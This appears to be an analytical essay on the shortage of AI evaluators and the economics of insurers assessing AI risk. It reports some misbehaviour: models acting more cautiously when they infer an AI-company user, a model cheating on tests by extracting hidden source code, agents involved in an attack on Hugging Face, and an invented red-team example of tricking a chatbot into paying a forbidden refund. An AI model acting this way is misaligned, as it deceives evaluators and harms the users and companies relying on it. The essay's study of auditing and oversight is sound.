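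A mistake in the evaluation carries through to all the work that relies on it. In August 2026 Transluce found that frontier models behave differently depending on who they infer is talking to them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The models tended to answer more cautiously when they inferred that the user worked for an AI company. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning doesn't. An evaluator working from an employee's account might therefore see safer behaviour than customers get. The effects were small on average, but an actuary would probably not know to ask about them.

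Few people combine these skills because each profession trains its own members. An actuary usually spends years passing exams in probability, finance and insurance, none of which cover how to make a language model fail. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, who says "the AI universe is a very small one". He thinks very few people can answer the technical questions about a developer or the related questions about how it governs itself.

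Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Few insurers could staff such a team, but they probably don't need to. American Nuclear Insurers doesn't employ a counterpart for every job at a power plant, and the most useful question to ask OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack was whether its monitoring was running. Chiodo's stronger point is that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. A reviewer who has never worked on a frontier model may not recognise when those people give an evasive answer.

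### How many evaluators there are

METR's team grew from about 20 people in October 2024, according to its *Head of People* advertisement, to 35 by August 2026, or about 36 percent a year. METR researcher Neev Parikh would like the whole field to be ten times larger. If the field grew at METR's rate, that would take seven and a half years.

In November 2026 METR's website listed 25 technical staff, excluding leadership. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100, but they work for the government. A rough guess, including people at Apollo, Transluce and some smaller groups, is that a few hundred people outside the developers can evaluate a frontier model in depth. The developers employ many more. In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter warning that AI may be advancing faster than people can control it, according to 金融界. Not all of the signatories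 are evaluators, but some might be willing to work for an auditor or an insurer.

Demand is growing faster than these organisations are. In October Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Work with that one developer involved the equivalent of about a quarter of the technical staff METR names. Illinois passed a law in July requiring outside audits of developers, although the profession it describes does not exist, as Bramwell (2026) complains in *Column*. Irwin reports that a Massachusetts bill would go further, requiring an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months.

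If each of those evaluations occupied six people for the full four months, like Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, five developers would need 30 evaluators all year. The bill's annual compliance audits would need more. Insurers would compete for the same people unless they could use the resulting reports. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are drafting a federal bill that would have the government do some of the work until there are enough independent auditors, but the government would also have to find people to do it.

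Insurers of deployers can find expertise more easily than insurers of frontier developers. Consultancies such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients, as Curi notes, and cybersecurity assessment firms such as Schellman, which Desai runs, can check a payment agent's access controls and logs. But Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complains that many evaluations measure only performance and ignore how much a model's responses vary. An underwriter needs to know that variation to decide how much to charge for uncertainty.

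### What evaluators earn

The best evaluators earn several times as much as an ordinary underwriter. The table compares METR's advertised pay ranges, the latest from its *Member of Technical Staff* listing, with other public figures. The figures for actuaries and underwriters are US government medians for the whole occupation, so a specialist in AI risk should earn more.

| Role | Date | Annual salary | Equity |
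|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist, METR | 2024 | $158,000–$365,000 | None |
| Research lead, METR | December 2025 | $250,000–$450,000 | None |
| Technical staff, METR | 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 | None |
| Head of preparedness, OpenAI | December 2025 | $555,000 | Yes |
| Research posts, UK AI Security Institute | 2025 | about £65,000–£145,000 | None |
| Actuary, United States | May 2024 | about $126,000 (median) | Varies |
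| Underwriter, United States | May 2024 | about $80,000 (median) | Varies |

The top of METR's salary range rose by 38 percent between 2024 and 2026 and the bottom by 81 percent, although the roles compared are not identical. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies. Its president, Chris Painter, agrees that the salaries are similar but points out that METR can't offer shares. At a frontier developer, the shares can be worth more than the salary. Anthropic's recent stock market listing should make its shares easier to sell, which makes a job there more attractive. The listing may also leave some employees rich enough to take a job that doesn't offer shares.

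AVERI's budget gives an idea of the full cost of employing such people. According to Kahn, it wants $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, which is about $464,000 per staff-year, including all other expenses. AVERI is a think tank and doesn't carry out audits, so an auditor with large computing bills might spend more. At AVERI's rate, six specialists would cost an insurer about $2.8 million a year. Whether premiums could cover that depends on how much insurance the insurer sells.

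METR's finances support Barnes's claim that money is not the main obstacle. METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. At AVERI's cost per person, that would be enough to employ METR's 35 staff for more than four years.

But the shortage may partly reflect how selective METR is. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits "strong interest from candidates" for its recent hiring, which included researchers from leading PhD programmes and former contractors. METR has asked applicants for evidence of outstanding achievement, and its hiring process can include several tests and a two-day trial. It needs people who can invent new ways to measure frontier models, while an insurer mostly needs people who can tell whether a measurement is any good. Some of the applicants METR turns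 down could probably do that.

### Who has moved into AI insurance

AIUC is the clearest example of people moving from AI companies into insurance. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was Anthropic's first hire for product and sales strategy, according to Gallin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15m seed round*. Rajiv Dattani previously led work for insurers as a partner at the consultancy McKinsey and was then chief operating officer of METR. Brandon Wang, the chief technology officer, previously founded a consumer underwriting business.

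Dattani is unusual in having worked in both fields, but he ran METR's operations and wasn't a researcher there. Kvist's job at Anthropic was commercial. Their careers show that AI insurance can attract founders who know the AI industry. They are weaker evidence that it can attract the researchers who test frontier models, since those researchers can earn up to $503,000 at METR without learning about insurance.

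Munich Re's in-house team has covered loan models and watch valuations, where someone can eventually check the answer. Its record doesn't show that an actuary could learn to judge whether a frontier model is hiding something. Brokers have mostly offered to act as interpreters. James Bullock-Webster of New Dawn Risk told Urosevic that insurance and technology "speak completely different languages" and that brokers can bring them together. An interpreter can help an underwriter understand a test report, but someone still has to run the test.

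### Mixed teams and trained underwriters

The obvious answer is to combine specialists rather than look for people who can do everything. Miles Brundage told Kahn that he imagines "dream teams" drawn from audit firms, companies that test computer security by trying to break in, AI safety non-profits and universities. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could subcontract work or form consortia. They also propose accreditation with specialty endorsements, which might let a security engineer qualify without being an expert on model behaviour.

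Such a team works well when the specialists can report their findings in terms an underwriter can use to set a price. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups, gives an invented example of AIUC auditing a customer-service chatbot. The auditors list what the chatbot can do, including issuing refunds. They then trick it into paying a refund that the company's policy forbids. The company adds a human check for large refunds, and the auditors repeat the attack until it fails. The underwriter needs to know the largest refund the chatbot can still pay by itself and how often the attack succeeded, but not how the trick works.

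With a frontier developer, the specialists' findings are much harder for actuaries to use. If a team of experts spends 40 hours trying and failing to break a model's safeguards against biological weapons, no actuary can convert that result into an annual frequency of losses. The evaluators would have to estimate the chance of a loss themselves, and most have never been asked for a number that someone will use to set a premium. An insurer could at least ask several of them separately and use the spread of their estimates to decide how much to add for uncertainty.

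Insurers can also train the underwriters they have. Underwriters could take courses on basic AI evaluation, just as the head of American Nuclear Insurers took courses on reactors. A good course would teach them to ask how many different situations a test covered, what the tester counted as a failure, and which version of the model was tested. An underwriter who asked the first question would notice if 3,000 clean runs came from only 100 situations. Frazier's courses at Texas already teach some of the skills auditors need, according to Irwin, so insurers would not have to design all the training themselves.

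A trained underwriter could use good evidence but not produce it. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated repeatedly in complex tests, for example by extracting hidden source code to find the answers. Someone who saw only the scores might have thought the model was simply very capable. METR sent its findings to OpenAI before the release, and the model was one of those involved in the Hugging Face attack the following month, 金融界 reports. An underwriter with access to those findings and a few weeks' training could have recognised them as a warning, but METR's researchers had to discover the cheating first.

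### Letting AI do some of the evaluating

If AI systems could do much of an evaluator's work, an insurer might need very few specialists. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the results. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. To track progress, METR gives models tasks that people have also completed and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. On its original plot, the length of the tasks that frontier models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

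METR got a much less encouraging result when it asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks were part of a wider study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they are getting harder to measure.

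The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In coding, someone has usually set the problem already, and a computer can check the model's answer. To design an evaluation, the model had to decide what was worth measuring, and experts with demanding standards judged its work. An insurer checking payment agents usually knows what it wants to measure, so AI could do a lot of that work now. Finding dangers that nobody has thought of is a larger part of the job at a frontier developer, so the failed evaluation designs matter more there. Performance is improving quickly, so both results will probably be out of date soon.

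AI can also save specialists a lot of reading. The Hugging Face investigators had to get through roughly 72 transcripts per person per day. An AI system could sort them and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, partly so that they can repeat checks as systems change.

However, the best tools come from the companies under assessment. An evaluator who used Claude to check Anthropic's models would rely on Anthropic for both the tool and the models being tested, and Claude might share a blind spot with them even if nobody at the company intended it. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it acknowledges using significant free tokens (units of model use) that they supply. A developer could make its next evaluation much more expensive by withdrawing its free tokens.

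An insurer could use one developer's model to check another's, or run a model on its own computers. It could also estimate how often the model misses faults by planting known ones in the material it checks. If the model found 45 of 50 planted faults, its miss rate for faults of that kind would probably be between about 3 and 22 percent. An expert would still have to choose realistic faults, and could not plant kinds that nobody has discovered.

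### People who move between developers and auditors

Many evaluators learned their trade at AI developers. Barnes and Brundage both came from OpenAI, and Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that developers' employees are well suited to evaluating models. They are right about the skills, but an insurer would still have to ask whether a reviewer could judge former colleagues strictly.

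Movement in the other direction, from insurers to developers, is probably more worrying. Kahn notes that people qualified to audit developers often get lucrative offers from those developers. A reviewer who hopes for such an offer has a reason to be lenient, and an insurer that trains someone for two years may then lose them to OpenAI. The insurer could hold back part of a reviewer's bonus for several years and reduce it if a developer they approved caused a large claim. That would discourage both leniency and early departure, but it would also make the job less attractive than one at METR.

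Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers. The shortage makes these expensive. An evaluator earning $400,000 who had to wait a year before joining a developer would lose that income unless someone else paid it, and many would avoid audit work for that reason. For people coming from developers, a narrower rule would do less damage. A former OpenAI researcher could assess Anthropic immediately but would have to wait a year or two before assessing OpenAI. With five frontier developers, that person could still assess the other four, provided they held no shares in any of them.

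Financial ties need separate rules. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, whereas AVERI has accepted them from current and former staff below executive level. Brundage described these donors to Kahn as people who want more accountability. An insurer would be wise to follow METR, because a reviewer's independence is hard to defend when its donors own shares in the company it reviews.

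Reviewers can lose their independence without changing jobs. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors among a developer's staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo thinks auditors who go to Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Insurers could rotate reviewers between developers every few months, but each new reviewer would need time to learn how the company works. Rotation therefore requires more reviewers, and the field already has too few.

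### Signs that the shortage is easing

Pay is the easiest indicator to track. If METR kept growing while its advertised salaries stopped rising, the supply of evaluators would be catching up with demand. Slower growth at still higher salaries would suggest the opposite. Other useful indicators are how long evaluators' vacancies stay open and whether several qualified firms compete for each audit that Illinois requires. A rise in the number of insurance employees with "AI" in their job titles would be much weaker evidence, since many of them may be using AI to process claims.

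Insurers could test how many specialists they need. They could give the same evaluation reports to newly trained underwriters and experienced evaluators, and ask both groups to estimate failure rates and list what the tests had missed. If the underwriters did nearly as well as the evaluators, an insurer could train most of its staff and hire only a few evaluators. If the underwriters missed the most serious gaps in the tests, training would not be enough, and insurers would have to compete with METR and the developers to hire experienced evaluators.

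## Whether the expertise pays for itself

An insurer that hires experienced evaluators has to recover their salaries from premiums or from the claims it avoids. So far, those premiums are small. In Insurance Thought Leadership, Proeve calls total premiums for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial".

### The cost of evaluation against the premium

Insurers often express a premium as a percentage of the policy limit. Trout reports typical rates of 0.3 to 3 percent for technology companies' errors-and-omissions cover. For a frontier developer's catastrophic risks, Trout's conversations with insurers suggest about 6 to 10 percent. The table applies rates from those ranges to two illustrative policies. The $30,000 evaluation and the ten-person team are assumptions, and the $464,000 per specialist comes from AVERI's budget.

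| | Deployer's errors-and-omissions policy | Frontier developer's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy limit | $5 million | $300 million |
| Rate | 1% | 8% |
| Annual premium | $50,000 | $24 million |
| Cost of assessment | $30,000 (one evaluation) | $4.64 million (ten specialists for a year) |
| Share of premium | 60% | about 19% |
| Share at the highest and lowest rates | 20% to 200% | 15% to 26% |

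On the smaller policy, commissions, salaries and taxes would take another $10,000 if they cost a fifth of the premium, as in the payment example. That leaves $10,000 for claims. If the insurer expects claims to cost half the premium, or $25,000, it should expect to lose $15,000 a year.

The larger policy can cover the team's cost, but the team still has to save the insurer at least that much. If the insurer again expects claims to cost half the premium, it is assuming roughly a 4 percent chance each year of paying the full $300 million. The team would pay for itself if its work cut that chance to about 2.5 percent. Nobody could confirm such a reduction from claims within a reasonable time, because even at 4 percent the insurer would expect only one such loss in 25 years.

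The high rate does more than the high limit to make the team affordable. At 1 percent, the $300 million policy would bring in $3 million, less than the team costs. A higher limit still helps, because testing a given agent costs about the same whatever the limit. If the deployer bought $50 million of cover at the same rate, the $30,000 evaluation would take 6 percent of the premium instead of 60 percent.

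A loss on one large policy can also ruin an insurer's results for the year, and regulators start to intervene when an insurer's capital runs low. Trout finds a similar pattern in pollution insurance. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful or improved their behaviour only slightly, while cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

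However, insurers usually share a policy of this size. An insurer that took $25 million of the $300 million would receive $2 million in premium, less than half the cost of the team. It would probably rely on whichever insurer had studied the developer most closely, and that insurer would bear the full cost unless the others agreed to contribute.

There would also be very few of these policies. If five frontier developers each bought one, premiums would total $120 million a year, and one full loss would use up two and a half years of premiums. A single insurer could cover all five with one team, which would cost about 4 percent of its premiums. If three insurers each hired a team to compete for the same five customers, they would spend about $14 million in total, mostly to learn the same things.

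Insurers of deployers can apply what they learn to many more customers than insurers of frontier developers can. Proeve reports that Armilla's underwriting draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. Armilla can presumably reuse much of that work, so later evaluations should have cost less than the first.

### Rivals and cheap entry

An insurer's competitors may gain more from its expertise than it does. Suppose the insurer spends $30,000 evaluating the payment company and persuades the company to train its reviewers, which cuts expected claims from $40,000 a year to $10,000, as in the earlier example. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* points out that the insurer is the main beneficiary of any improvement made after it has sold the policy. If the company acts on the first day, the insurer saves $30,000 in the first year and breaks even.

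To make a profit, the insurer has to keep the customer for a second year and charge more than the new risk justifies. But a rival that spent nothing on the evaluation can offer the company the $20,000 premium that now fits its risk. The company might also decide that it needs less insurance, though Trout notes that this would not be possible if the law required cover. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance as evidence that insurers with a monopoly spend more on preventing losses.

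Insurers also benefit from entering new markets cheaply. According to Trout, they usually offer low limits, do little modelling and learn about the risk from claims. They may even charge too little at first, because more customers bring more data. Some cyber insurers are already entering the AI market cheaply. Corgi sells AI cover as an add-on to other policies, and in July 2026 Cowbell added some AI questions to its cyber risk rating system. Proeve expects most specialist cyber firms to do something similar.

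An individual underwriter may be tempted to wait and see even on a $300 million policy, where a single claim could be disastrous. Trout notes a suggestion in the insurance literature that when claims take years to arrive, underwriters can sell underpriced policies now and leave the losses to their successors.

### Liability for what an insurer finds

Proeve's warning that an insurer may be safer not knowing about a client's weaknesses has a basis in American law. People generally have no duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who undertakes to reduce a danger must take reasonable care if others rely on the work. Logue (2015) explains in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* how courts apply this rule to insurers that inspect a customer's premises. If a factory's insurer checks a machine and misses a fault, a worker later injured by it may be able to sue the insurer.

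Logue's research assistants found 171 reported cases of this kind against insurers, in 41 jurisdictions. Of these, 107 involved insurance for workplace injuries and 33 involved property insurance, often for boilers and other machinery. In the boiler cases, insurers lost about as often as they won. Some officials at large insurers told Logue that they avoided getting too involved in customers' safety decisions because they feared such suits. Logue could not verify this because only the insurers have the necessary data.

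The cases usually depend on whether anyone relied on the inspection. An insurer can argue that it inspected only to decide whether to sell a policy and at what price, and some courts accept this. Many insurers also state in their policies that an inspection doesn't mean the premises are safe, but courts differ on whether to enforce these disclaimers. So an AI insurer probably takes less legal risk when it tests an agent to set a price than when it tells the customer how to fix the agent. Selling a safety certificate is riskier still, because a certificate is meant to persuade others to rely on it.

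The danger of lawsuits seems too small to explain why so few insurers test AI systems. The 171 cases include a boiler case from 1890, so they are few for such a long period, although the count leaves out suits settled privately. Workplace injury insurers face most of the suits, yet anecdotal evidence suggests they are among the most active inspectors. Most of the cases concern physical injuries, and it is unclear how far courts would extend the rule to an AI agent that sends money to the wrong account.

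Some states have passed laws that protect insurers from these suits. A similar law for AI inspections would remove one reason for insurers not to inspect. But as Logue points out, an insurer that nobody can sue also has less reason to inspect carefully, and AI evaluations are easy to do badly.

### When expertise earns money

An insurer can profit from expertise by using it to choose customers. In the payment example, four-fifths of the companies are careful and should pay about $10,600, but an insurer that can't identify them charges everyone $20,000. A rival with a reliable test could offer the careful companies a lower price and leave the careless ones to the first insurer. It would have to test five applicants for every four it accepted. With the same commissions and taxes, testing would be profitable if each test cost less than about $6,000.

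A $30,000 evaluation is far too expensive for that, but an automated test might not be. According to the Cato Institute's *Repairing Insurance Markets*, insurers slow to match such rivals either correct their prices or go out of business. So cheaper tests could push even reluctant insurers to acquire expertise.

Advice can also bring in money. Trout says that large companies with enough assets to absorb most of their own losses often still value the risk management that comes with insurance, such as consulting on computer security. A payment company might well pay for help in setting up human checks. OpenAI would have less use for an insurer's advice on controlling agents, since its own staff know more about them. But an insurer that covered several developers could, with their permission, tell each one's staff what had gone wrong at the others, which they would not otherwise know.

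A reinsurer can spread the cost further because it serves many insurers. Munich Re already supplies the expertise behind Mosaic's AI policies. If 20 insurers shared the ten-person team through a reinsurer, each would pay about $230,000 a year. A small insurer might neglect the risk that policies sold by different insurers all depend on the same model, but the reinsurer would have a direct interest in it.

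Finally, insurers can pay for research together and let everyone use the results. Logue's example is the institute through which large American insurers test how well cars protect people in a crash. A newer institute studies damage to buildings, especially from natural disasters. Both share their findings with the public. Insurers gain no advantage over each other this way, but they also don't have to worry that a rival will copy their work for free.

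### Underwriters Laboratories

American fire insurers used this approach when electricity was new. William Merrill, a young engineer, inspected the electrical installations at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago. The next year he opened a testing laboratory above a fire patrol station with two employees and $350 of equipment. Two regional insurers' organisations gave the laboratory modest support, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. It became Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901.

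By 1912 the fire insurers' national association had paid for the laboratory's buildings and received no rent or dividends in return. Manufacturers paid most of the running costs through fees for testing their products. The association's president gave these details in a speech reprinted by Schulte (2011) in *Fire Protection History-Part 49*. According to *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, the insurers' direct support ended 22 years after the laboratory's founding, when manufacturers' fees had made it self-sustaining.

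This is an encouraging precedent on cost. The insurers had to pay to establish the laboratory but not to support it forever, because manufacturers were willing to pay for its label. Suppose the 60 or so insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026 set up a laboratory with 30 specialists. At AVERI's cost per person, each insurer would pay about $230,000 a year until developers and deployers took over the funding. The laboratory would then depend for its income on the companies it tested, as credit rating agencies depend on the companies they rate.

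Merrill thought a laboratory had to do more than test samples. In a 1914 speech, reprinted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (2012), he said that 60 percent of the work took place outside the laboratory's own plant. Its inspectors visited about 1,000 factories, daily if necessary, and labelled only products that matched the approved sample. In some industries they also collected labelled products after months or years of use and tested them again. An AI testing laboratory would similarly have to check that deployers were still using the version it had tested and that that version still behaved as expected.

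The laboratory's approach is harder to copy for AI because AI changes so quickly. The laboratory and the makers of rubber-covered wire took five years to agree on how to apply the standard, and developers would replace their models many times in five years. A manufacturer of fire hoses also sued the insurers' association, calling it a monopoly in restraint of trade. People have successfully sued the laboratory over its safety work, according to Logue, so insurers that send testing to an outside body move the legal risk there.

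The laboratory's successors now test some AI products. In March 2026 UL Solutions (2026) announced its first AI safety certificates, for an energy management system and a platform for running smart buildings. Both products are much closer to the electrical equipment Merrill tested than to a frontier model.

### Whether crude pricing is good enough

All this spending may be unnecessary. Trout accepts that insurers may struggle to price individual AI systems, but argues that they can still do some good if their prices are right on average. Insurers can easily check a company's size, its sector and how widely it uses AI. Trout says these facts have been enough to keep cyber insurance profitable.

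The usual measure is the loss ratio, or claims as a share of premiums. Trout gives a normal target of 40 to 60 percent. In 2017 two worldwide cyberattacks hit insurers, with NotPetya costing them about $3 billion and WannaCry about $60 million, but the loss ratio for US cyber insurance was only 32.4 percent that year. Between 2015 and 2017, only about 5 percent of the insurers that sold the largest and most complex policies paid out more in claims than they earned in premiums.

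These figures are good evidence that an insurer can survive without knowing much about each customer. They provide little evidence about whether the insurer charged riskier customers more, as Trout acknowledges. Trout also attributes part of the profit to exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. That weakens the comparison with frontier AI, because the law Trout proposes would remove both protections.

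Trout's better argument is about how much of a risky activity a company does, which economists separate from how carefully the company does it. A driver, for example, can reduce accidents by driving less or by driving more carefully. A premium based on size rises as a developer sells more AI. Trout thinks competition leads developers to release products faster and more widely than is good for society. If so, higher premiums could reduce harm by slowing them down, even if no developer became more careful.

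How much developers would slow down depends on the price. If a developer doubled its business and its premium rose from $24 million to $48 million, the extra cost would be less than 2 percent of what Anthropic paid to settle its copyright case. An increase that small seems unlikely to delay a major release. A $2 billion policy at the same 8 percent rate would cost $160 million, which a developer would notice more.

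Revenue is also a poor measure of activity for a company that uses its most capable models only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a test and served no customers. A premium based on sales would not have risen if OpenAI had run ten times as many such tests. An insurer could base the premium on computing power instead, but the developer would have to report its internal use, and someone would have to check the report.

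Schwarcz and Wolff object that a company gains little from better safeguards if its premium stays the same. They also expect insurers that cannot assess safety to focus on reducing what they might have to pay in court. An insurer might supply lawyers, or insist on safeguards that look good to a judge but make little difference to the system. A developer could then pay a large premium and satisfy all its insurer's conditions without becoming any safer.

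This objection applies more strongly to deployers than to frontier developers. If a deployer's policy covers nearly all of a likely loss, the premium gives the deployer one of its main financial reasons to be careful. A developer with $300 million of cover would have to pay the rest of a multibillion-dollar claim itself, as long as it could afford to, so it has a strong reason to avoid large losses whatever the insurer charges. That reason is weaker for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company anyway, and crude pricing does not strengthen it.

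Car insurance offers some evidence that closer observation makes people more careful. Trout cites an American study in which the drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and then became 30 percent safer still. An insurer can monitor a car cheaply all year. Similar monitoring is easier to imagine for a payment agent's transactions than for a developer's research.

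One could test whether the expertise pays for itself by comparing the loss ratios of AI insurers that test their customers with those of insurers that don't. The insurers would need to sell similar policies to similar companies, and the comparison would have to include the cost of testing. If testing reduced claims from 50 to 40 percent of premiums but cost 15 percent of premiums, the insurer would be worse off. Comparing claims per customer would also be useful, because an insurer can lower its loss ratio just by raising its prices.

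Even a clear difference in claims might only mean that the testers had picked safer customers. To see whether prices make companies more careful, an insurer could offer a discount for better controls to half its deployers, chosen at random, and compare the two groups' error rates a year later. If the companies offered the discount improved no more than the others, Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint about crude prices would matter much less. There are too few frontier developers for such an experiment, but an insurer could offer each of them a lower premium for a specific control, such as continuous monitoring of internal agents, and see whether any adopted it.
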